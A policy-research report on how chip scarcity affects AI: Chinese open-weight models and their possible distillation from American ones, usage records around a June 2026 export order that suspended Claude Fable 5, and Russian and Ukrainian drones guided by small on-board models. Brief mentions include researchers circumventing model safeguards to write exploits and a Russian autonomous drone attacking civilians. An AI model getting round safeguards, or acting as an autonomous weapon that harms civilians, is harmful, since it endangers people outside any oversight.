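Jin and colleagues add that Chinese policy documents link open-source technology to resilience, because a model that runs on a user's own machines doesn't depend on a foreign company's permission. The export controls made that argument more persuasive. They probably strengthened an existing policy, and open-source AI might well have spread without them.

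### Close to the frontier, with help from it

Chip scarcity does not seem to have limited China to crude models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that Moonshot's selection left out long documents, serious mathematics and anything related to safety. The choice of test changes the result a great deal. Kimi K3's lag is only 1.2–1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to short programming and agent tasks, but 4.4–5.3 months on Epoch's broader index. On a difficult mathematics test it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a similar estimate for V4 Pro in reasoning, of 3–6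 months behind the frontier.

Z.ai has kept up under a stricter ban. It is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Even so, scaling01 estimates that Z.ai's scores on Epoch's index have risen by 16.2 points a year, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and at least 18 for Anthropic.

These models still took a lot of computing power to train. V4 Pro's training would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four weeks at the speed assumed earlier, not counting experiments or later training. The natural experiment therefore shows that developers can get close to the frontier with fewer advanced chips than the leaders have, but not what they could do with none.

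Chinese developers have probably also relied on the leaders' models. Distillation lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without paying to discover them. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek doing this, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. That detail alone proves little, since a model could pick up the phrase from the many ChatGPT outputs on the internet. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China refers to federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models.

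Nobody knows how much of the progress this explains. scaling01 notes that Chinese developers began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index around August to October 2025, which could be a sign of large-scale distillation. But followers often improve faster than leaders because they know what is possible, and developers can train specifically for well-known tests. DeepSeek also uses distillation in an ordinary way, training specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields and then combining their skills in V4.

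### What a worldwide shock would change

Chinese developers withstood the controls partly because chips were plentiful elsewhere, so smugglers could buy them and companies like Megaspeed could fill data centres with them. A global supply shock would cut off both sources. A severe shortage would also stop legal sales, because the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that their sales to China won't delay any American order, and no exporter could honestly do that.

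Training would still be possible because the old chips would still work. The 200,000 chips in Colossus 1 could in principle repeat V4 Pro's final training run in less than two days. Paying for the chip time would be harder. The run needs about 6.7 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $13 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 works out to at most $8.60 per chip-hour. At that price, the run would cost $58 million, and the cost of the experiments before it would rise in proportion. A company that gives its model away would struggle to justify that expense while paying customers were competing for the same chips.

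Developers with their own data centres would be in a better position. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which concentrate their limited computing on one main model at a time, with Alibaba, which can support models in a range of sizes. Alibaba makes many of the best models that fit on home machines. If it kept publishing them, home users would lose less than the owners of large servers who rely on the other three developers. But Alibaba also sells computing, and in a shortage it would have the same reason as other cloud companies to put those customers first.

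Distillation would also become harder if American companies rationed access to their best models, because a competitor could less easily collect millions of answers unnoticed.

Users could keep improving the models that fit on their own machines for some time after new releases slowed down. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight models with versions that other people had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and the advantage was greatest for small models. Much of that improvement is for specialised tasks, and there is probably a limit to how much further training can improve an old model.

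If SMIC's plants kept running, Chinese developers could have an advantage over smaller companies elsewhere that depend entirely on Nvidia. The advantage would probably be limited, given CSIS's doubts about SMIC's technology.

### Signs that future releases may be restricted

The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Their licences became more permissive until 2025. Alibaba limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research but released Qwen3 under a licence that allows almost any use. The House report finds that licences have since become more restrictive, with some new ones requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses while receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing. A chip shortage would increase those losses.

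Beijing could also intervene. According to the House report, it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The report argues that Americans should stop depending on Chinese AI, so it has a reason to emphasise this possibility. However, Meinhardt and colleagues had raised a similar concern a year earlier. They saw no sign of an imminent change, but thought a serious accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open-weight models quickly. The government still publicly supports openness, and at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Xi called on China and other countries to encourage open-source development.

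A worldwide chip shock could change that support. A government short of chips might withhold its best models as a strategic asset, or keep releasing them so that other countries depend on them even more. Either way, its decision would affect only new releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Chinese rules give the authorities no power to recall copies held abroad, and that American chip controls can't stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

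## Usage records: memory prices, rationing and the June 2026 shutdown

Chinese developers kept publishing strong models despite the export controls, and in 2026 customers adopted them on a huge scale. During the same months, memory grew scarcer and some AI companies limited use. If scarcity caused the adoption, these customers' usage records would be the best real-world evidence for the third step of the chain, in which users move to open-weight models.

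The longest record comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. *State of AI* covers 13 months of its traffic, up to November 2025. The researchers used metadata on billions of requests, such as the model chosen, the number of tokens in and out, and the account's billing location, but never saw what users wrote. They counted a model as open if its developer had published the weights. At the time, OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers, and more than half of its use came from outside the United States.

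By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. Much of the growth came from Chinese models, whose weekly share of traffic rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The open-weight share jumped when a strong new model came out and then mostly held, so people were probably using these models for real work and not just trying them.

The rise continued in 2026. By mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from China, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to November 22.

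Much of this comes from one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show about 631 trillion tokens for the ten most-used models in the thirty days to early December, and two versions of that model handled 61% of them. Only two of the ten models belonged to Anthropic or OpenAI. Shares on the platform can also change quickly. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic in one week.

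### Tokens and money

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, which carries requests from finished applications to AI developers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for under 4% of spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives the July figures, while Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) give those for August.

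| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Change in average price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | Flat |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Down 13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | Down 23.2% |

By October 19 the token share had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

These shares imply that the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much as the average open-weight one in June, six times as much in July and eight times in August. That is close to the price gap Demirer and colleagues found a year earlier, so the growth of open-weight models hasn't made them much more expensive relative to closed ones.

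Token shares also overstate how much work open-weight models do. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. If customers split their tokens equally between the two, GLM-5.2 would complete only 28% of the tasks. Token shares are less misleading when GLM-5.2 is compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which uses about 41,000 tokens.

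Most customers who moved to open-weight models don't seem to have switched from frontier models. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The change was largest in consumer applications such as personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in one month and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Much of the early shift was therefore routine work moving from closed models to cheaper open-weight ones.

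Anthropic, by contrast, took 65% of July spending with 30% of the tokens. Vercel concludes that customers first decide what quality of model a task needs, then look for a low price at that quality. If so, DeepSeek's cheap models were never competing with Opus.

The first real exception came in July, when customers bought GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 for long agent tasks that had mostly gone to closed models. These two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. The four largest American developers' share of spending fell to 89%, after being at least 93% in each of the previous seven months. Google accounted for most of that loss, and Anthropic's share rose.

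### Who the records leave out

Both platforms mainly serve developers who build applications with other companies' models. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, so its customers are probably much more willing to switch than most people. Neither platform's records cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or models that people run on their own machines.

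Vercel's figures for June and July also leave out some open-weight models. They count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only where those companies serve their own models. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are missing, so the true share was higher. All the open-weight use that the figures do count therefore depended on a service run by the model's developer, much as use of Claude does. If DeepSeek had lost its chips, its customers in these figures would have lost their service too, unless they found another host.

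Databricks, whose software many large firms use to manage data, publishes a separate index based on anonymised traffic from thousands of enterprises. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of these enterprises' tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Large firms started switching later than Vercel's customers, which fits the idea that they are less sensitive to price, but they then switched quickly.

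All of these platforms are small parts of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day through customer-adapted models alone. OpenRouter, the platform on which most studies rely, handles less than that in total, at 210 trillion a week, or 30 trillion a day. Amazon and Microsoft also host open-weight models, but Lambert hasn't seen either break down its usage by type of model.

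### The squeeze of 2026

With memory prices soaring and the largest cloud companies short of computing capacity, the average price of a token on Vercel's gateway rose by almost 20% in May. In June, the price of closed frontier models rose by about 12% per token.

These increases are weak evidence of a shortage. Vercel values every token at the developer's list price, so the average cost per token rises when customers choose more expensive models, even if no company has raised its prices. OpenAI's average, for example, rose by about half relative to the market in June, when customers sent it less work overall but more of the costly kind.

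Spending on the gateway grew by 27% in June and 37% in July, or 74% over the two months. The number of tokens doubled over the same period, so customers paid more mainly because they used more. A firm with a fixed AI budget has the same reason to move some tasks to a cheaper model as it would after a price rise. Blake describes a product launched in April to control companies' token use, and mentions that a user at the 99th percentile spends 281 times as much as the median user. A company could therefore cut its bill substantially by moving a few of its heaviest users to a cheaper model.

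Anthropic limited use of Claude Fable 5 in July, after the model came back from the June shutdown. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Anthropic set a weekly usage cap of 50%, apparently half of a subscriber's normal allowance, and planned to charge for the model through separate credits after July 7. Coding and debugging requests went automatically to Opus 4.8. People who reached the cap could therefore use another closed model in the same subscription, where Anthropic could still monitor them. The cap might have been due to a shortage of computing power or to caution after the government's order, but the post doesn't establish which.

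OpenRouter's paid token use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November while spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token therefore fell by 83%. Some of that drop came from people choosing cheaper models, so it doesn't show that computing got cheaper. But paid use would hardly have grown 44-fold if a shortage had been severe enough to push people out of frontier services.

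Model prices were stable in July, but the average price fell 13.6%, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. Vercel calculates that the average would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models.

### Scarcity or better models

The timing is evidence against scarcity as the cause of the shift. Open-weight models had already reached a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, before memory prices rose sharply, and the big jumps in their share came when developers released new models.

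Those models were also much better than their predecessors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. That discount is much smaller than the tenfold gap in average token prices, so customers who choose the model are probably doing so partly for its quality.

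Kimi K3 gives some support to this reading. After its release on July 16, Moonshot's total traffic on Vercel's gateway more than quadrupled, while use of its older models fell only slightly. K3 also had the highest requirements of any recent open-weight release, and requests to it were about twelve times as long as those to the earlier Kimi K2.5. People who only wanted to save money could have used DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. A quarter of the established teams cut their cost per token by more than 30% in July, but another quarter raised theirs by at least 20%, typically because they had been using very cheap models before.

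Customers on Vercel's gateway rarely stay with one model for long. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for models there. In July, 81% of tokens went to models the gateway hadn't offered six months earlier. With that much turnover, open-weight models can gain a large share in a few months simply because several good ones come out in a row, and closed models could presumably win it back the same way.

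OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity has the same problem. EconoTimes reports it as 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. New models and growing interest in AI probably raised use while prices were also falling, so the first figure probably doesn't mean that a 1% fall in price by itself brought 5.5% more use. The fourth-quarter figure is close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate of just above one, and seems a better guide to what a price rise would do.

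Scarcity may still have helped indirectly, because a closed developer that can sell all its capacity at high prices has little reason to offer a very cheap model. Anthropic's least expensive model in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost about a sixth. Customers who wanted to pay much less than Haiku's price had to leave Anthropic. If chips had been plentiful, Anthropic might have competed harder for these customers, though it may simply prefer to sell better models.

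Most of the shift probably came from open-weight models getting better and cheaper, and some of the rest from tight budgets. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's order of June 2026 is a more direct test, because it took a frontier model away from paying customers overnight. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company reportedly prompted the order by warning officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

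Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everybody. On June 26 a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, but it did not cover Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert dates the end of the order to June 30, and Fable 5 was back on Vercel's gateway the next day.

The department relied on a new legal basis, treating use of a model over the internet as an export. Three of its own published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software. One customer with staff in Canada sued. If the courts accept the department's reading, the US government could cut off foreign users of other hosted American models in the same way, even without a chip shortage.

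Customers could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's other older models and every competitor's existing models. The exception was OpenAI's new GPT-5.6, which went first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The loss of Fable 5 was also small. In its first four days it had received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, and few companies could have built anything important on a model they had used for less than a week.

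*Quantitative Analysis* collected each developer's weekly share of the tokens in users' prompts on OpenRouter:

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
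| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Total prompt tokens | 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

Fable 5 was available for part of the second week and not at all in the last two. According to the post, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, and most of them went to Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2.

The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Anthropic's 20.7% share was a peak caused by the launch of Fable 5. Its share fell only 1.5 points compared with the week before the launch, and because the market had grown, it handled over a fifth more tokens at the end of June than at the start. DeepSeek and Google both lost more of their share than Anthropic did over the four weeks. OpenAI gained 1.6 points after the second week, so a good part of the work that left Anthropic could have gone to another closed developer.

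The weekly shares also overstate Z.ai's rise by starting it at zero. They seem to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8% of the total, according to the post's daily figures. With both models included, Z.ai's share rose from about 1.8% to 7.2%.

The main difficulty is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the shutdown. It was a strong programming model at a low price, and developers would have tried it even without the shutdown. But for three full days, June 13 to 15, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 wasn't yet out. Customers who wanted an open-weight replacement for Fable 5 could have switched to GLM-5.1, yet its daily traffic fell to 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. The first two days were a weekend, but traffic was also below its usual level on the Monday.

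Then on June 16, the day of the new release, GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion tokens, and the next day to 345 billion. By June 20 it had fallen to 31 billion as users moved to GLM-5.2. Perhaps some software sent requests to the old model until the new one was ready, or developers may have tried both. Either explanation ties the surge to the release rather than the shutdown. Three days is a short test, and some customers may have needed longer to find a substitute, but this is the only part of the month in which the two causes don't overlap.

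The weekly figures end on June 29, so the best evidence of what happened after that comes from Vercel. Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the order, and the model accounted for 13.2% of all spending in July. Nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. A large majority of new users would be normal, since most teams had no chance to try the model in its first four days, though Vercel interprets the figure as a change of customers.

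Open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 29% in June to 36% in July, even with Fable 5 back on sale, and much of the new open-weight spending went to Z.ai. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 during the shutdown may have liked it and stayed. The simpler explanation is that open-weight use had been growing since April and continued to grow.

In a Reuters interview about GLM-5.2, an analyst predicted "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send it some of their work and keep using other models too. The usage records fit that prediction quite well. The shutdown may still affect how people respond to the next one. Several firms afterwards advised companies to keep a second model ready, and a company that has one can switch within hours. The second model might just as well be a closed one.

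GLM-5.2 is far too large for an ordinary machine, so the customers in these records moved from one data centre to another.

### Why companies choose open weights

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China spent seven months investigating why American firms adopt Chinese models. The inquiry included document requests and briefings involving three such firms: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. In their November 2026 report, the committees conclude that firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They don't list a shortage of computing power or trouble getting access to a closed model among the main reasons.

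Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Together that is about four jobs a second, which doesn't need a frontier model or very many chips. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that Airbnb runs the models on an American service provider's infrastructure. The company controls the models and can train them further without owning the machines.

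DoorDash has experimented more. Its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company put 25 model families to serious use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. At $2 an hour, that sum pays for one data-centre chip for about fifteen weeks, so some of these uses may be small. Smalley (2026) mentions in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used such models for taking inventory, as well as for customer service and programming.

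Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, by further training an open-weight model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Cursor's users got it through a closed commercial product and had no particular reason to think they were using an open-weight model.

Firms like DoorDash could respond to a chip shock within days for much of their work. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Firms can also switch back, and Cursor may drop its Chinese models because of the political risk, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).

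Three companies are a small sample, and the committees chose them to illustrate a trend they want to stop. Still, the committees had access to internal records that no usage index includes. The report says what the company had paid a Chinese developer in only two cases, Airbnb and DoorDash. Neither had paid anything, so spending figures would miss both entirely.

### Signs of local use

There is very little direct evidence of people running models on their own machines. The most common measure is downloads. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the past year. That share indicates which models people prefer, but not how many people run them or where. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, and an automated test may download the same file every night. A download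 by Airbnb's engineers also counts the same as one by a student with a gaming card.

No survey seems to have asked users repeatedly, as prices changed, which models they run and on what hardware. There also seems to be no public count of the servers that companies run for themselves. The committees describe the use of downloadable models as hard to track, since anyone can get one without a contract.

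Sales of ordinary devices, which are easy to count, show no sign of a move to local use. Smartphone shipments are falling and memory is expensive.

Many people also use hosted versions of models small enough to run at home. In early December, one of the fastest-growing models on OpenRouter was Qwen4 35B A3B, which handled 501 billion tokens in its first week. As its name indicates, it has 35 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it would take up about 17.5 GB and fit on a top gaming card. Its users may not own such a card, or may find a hosted copy cheaper and less trouble. If people use hosting even for a model this small, fairly few are likely to set up their own machine until hosting becomes expensive or unreliable.

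Some buyers insist on running models themselves for reasons that have little to do with price. The House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network with no connection to the internet. An army can't depend on a service that an enemy might cut off, so it will accept a weaker model that it can run itself.

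## Case reports: AI built with cheap chips in Russia and Ukraine

Russia is the closest example of a large economy that has lost its legal supply of advanced AI chips. Western governments began restricting its access to microelectronics after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and tightened the restrictions much further after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to Хартия'97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Russian supercomputers run on outdated processors and the country makes no advanced chips.

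CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the Russian government's AI strategy aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the chip speed in the earlier training example, about 2,500 data-centre chips would meet the target. If the target refers to the more precise arithmetic common in supercomputer ratings, meeting it would take several times as many chips, but still far fewer than the 200,000 in xAI's Colossus 1.

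Some chips still reach Russia despite the sanctions, mainly through China and Hong Kong, according to CSIS. Russian firms have brought in servers by "parallel import", which means buying goods abroad without the maker's consent. This route may be closing, since CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that such deliveries have fallen sharply from the thousands. There seems to be no public count of the advanced chips in Russia, but because some still arrive, the case tests the effect of an expensive and unreliable supply rather than none at all.

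### What Russian developers train and what they borrow

Sber, a state-controlled bank, trains its own models. It published two GigaChat 3 models in November 2025, according to Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). Sber says in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that it trained both from scratch, "without relying on foreign base weights". The larger model's design is close to DeepSeek's, though. It has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion per token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek R1.

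The training data for the next version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it generated by other models, according to its model card. One pass through those tokens alone would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or five weeks on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. The card doesn't name the models that generated the text, so Sber may have trained on text from foreign models without starting from their weights.

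On the eleven tests where the card gives scores for both, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averages 66.6% and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 averages 64.8%. Sber chose the tests, and several are in Russian. Even on this favourable comparison, GigaChat took at least eight months to match DeepSeek, which was itself behind the frontier. In September 2026 Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, and Alexander Krainov of the search company Yandex acknowledged that Russian AI lags behind Chinese and American AI, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

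Yandex also trains models itself. Featherless' *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025) lists a small one that learned from 15 trillion tokens, which would take about three weeks on the same 1,000 chips. Sber has since released GigaChat 3.5, and IT Brief UK reports its statement that the architecture is its own. Parameter counts from ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* and the other model pages show where these models could run:

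| Model | Released | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion | 4 GB |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | November 2025 | 10 billion | 5 GB |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | November 2025 | 702 billion | 351 GB |
| GigaChat 3.5 | July 2026 | 432 billion | 216 GB |

The two small models fit on an ordinary laptop. The large ones need a server, and the sample command for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra spreads it over sixteen chips. Sber has kept building models that need many advanced chips despite losing legal access to them.

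T-Bank, an online bank, borrows more. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, derived from Alibaba's Qwen3. T-Bank spent about 120 million rubles (roughly $1.5 million) on the model, according to www1.ru's *T-Bank Launches Russian Language Model T-Pro 2.0* (2025), which suggests it further trained an existing model rather than building a new one. Tokenizers made mainly for other languages tend to cut Russian words into many pieces, and each piece takes the same computing power to process. Because T-Pro 2.0 uses fewer pieces per word, it reportedly needs half the computing power of its Chinese counterparts, though this kind of reduction applies only to Russian text.

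CSIS says that Russia builds on foreign open-weight models instead of developing large ones from scratch. This fits most Russian developers but conflicts with what Sber and Yandex have released. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that large Russian companies mostly use GigaChat or YandexGPT, while start-ups and research groups choose models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

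Russian businesses are also adopting more Chinese models because the models are cheap and can run on Russian infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). This is some support for the third step of the chain, in which users move to open-weight models. But "Russian infrastructure" includes data centres. And because OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve Russia, Russian firms would have had reason to look for open-weight models even with plenty of chips.

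### Why drones carry small models

The war in Ukraine provides a much clearer example of AI running on cheap local hardware. Small attack drones send video to their pilots by radio, and both armies jam these signals, often most heavily around valuable targets. A pilot may lose control just before the drone arrives. Software on board can then finish the approach by following an object the pilot has already picked out. A model in a data centre couldn't do this, because jamming would also cut the drone's link to it.

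The other reasons are weight, power and cost. An onboard computer reduces the payload a drone can carry and draws power from its battery. Most attack drones fly only once, and an expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* sees no point in putting anything sophisticated and expensive on them.

The task is also narrow enough for a small model. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that software trained for specific, predictable tasks doesn't need much processing power or memory. A vision model with 10 million parameters takes up 10 megabytes at one byte per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter language model that fits on a gaming card needs 1,600 times as much memory, even at 4 bits per parameter.

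Armies would probably still put small models on drones if advanced chips were plentiful. Ukrainian developers settled on small models just as Russian ones did, though Ukraine faces no Western chip sanctions. China does ban sales of some drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine. Some Ukrainian teams prefer small models even on servers. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that a Defence Ministry team called Avengers got much better accuracy on drone footage from several specialised models than from one general model.

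Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable adds weight and shortens the flight, so the choice between cable and on-board software depends on range and payload as well as price.

### Scale, price and hit rates

In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Ukraine had published no target for 2025, but Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS studies, estimated that the military wanted the share to reach at least half that year. Breaking Defense (2025) put that at about a million drones.

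One Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50–100. A million of them would cost $50–100 million. The same money would buy 900 to 1,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at Matsuoka's price, a small order for a large cloud company.

The most quoted result is that on-board guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS got these figures from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not from a controlled trial. Several interviewees agreed on them, but some of the companies sell such systems, and units may use the better drones on easier targets or give them to better pilots. A hit means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may not destroy it.

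Skilled pilots gain less. The same study gives their success rate without the software as 30–50%. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100:

| | Hit rate | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | 15% | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | $1,250 |
| With guidance | 75% | $800 |

On these figures, which use an assumed drone price, the software pays for itself in both cases, but it mainly lets an ordinary pilot do better than an expert. Learning to use the autonomous functions takes less than a day on average, which matters to an army short of people.

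Russia has also favoured cheap systems. Volunteers and civilian engineers first built the Molniya, a simple attack drone, in garage workshops, and the government then paid for mass production. The basic version cost about $300 at first, while the Lancet, a more sophisticated weapon with a similar role, costs around $50,000. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI guidance, which follows a moving shape without recognising what it is. The launch figures show that Russia could afford to use the Molniya in larger numbers, though they don't measure how often either weapon hit its target.

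Sanctions have done little to keep the electronics needed for AI out of Russian drones. CSIS searched a Ukrainian database of parts recovered from the drones and found 705 that could support AI, including processors, memory and sensors. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial ones, which are hard to restrict because so many shops and distributors sell them.

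### Testing before use and known errors

There is little public evidence on testing. The Avengers team measures false positives on footage its models haven't seen in training, which shows vehicles under camouflage, in bushes or behind nets. That is good practice, but CSIS gives no error rates for the models.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a reported false-positive rate of 1.6%. This could mean that 1.6% of its alerts are false, which would make it very reliable. It could also mean that 1.6% of harmless sounds set it off. In that case, if it heard 1,000 harmless sounds for every 10 real threats, it would raise 16 false alarms for at most 10 correct ones. Zvook only warns people, so they can check an alert before acting on it.

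Decoys, camouflage, fog, snow and crowded cities are known to make target recognition less reliable. Developers have to retrain their models as the enemy changes its methods, so test results soon go out of date. Testing under the wrong conditions is also a problem. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which didn't account for heavy jamming, and the drone performed badly in Ukraine. Another American company, Shield AI, had to show at a test range that its larger reconnaissance drone could work despite seven jammers. Ukrainian forces then tried it near the front before ordering more than 200.

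Ukraine's main safeguard is that a person chooses the target. This protects against a model that mistakes a bus for a truck, as long as the pilot can see the difference. It offers less protection once the drone is on its final approach and the link has failed, because the pilot can no longer stop it.

Russia has probably gone further. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Drones that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. The later drones have no signal to jam, but nobody can call off their attacks. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. This was before versions without modems appeared, so an operator may have played some part. CSIS says Russia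 kept using and modifying the drone despite civilian casualties.

Russian developers appear to do much of their testing in combat, and the state pays to mass-produce whatever works. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control, but the law may not change this practice, because the draft that CSIS examined in the spring exempted defence and security uses.

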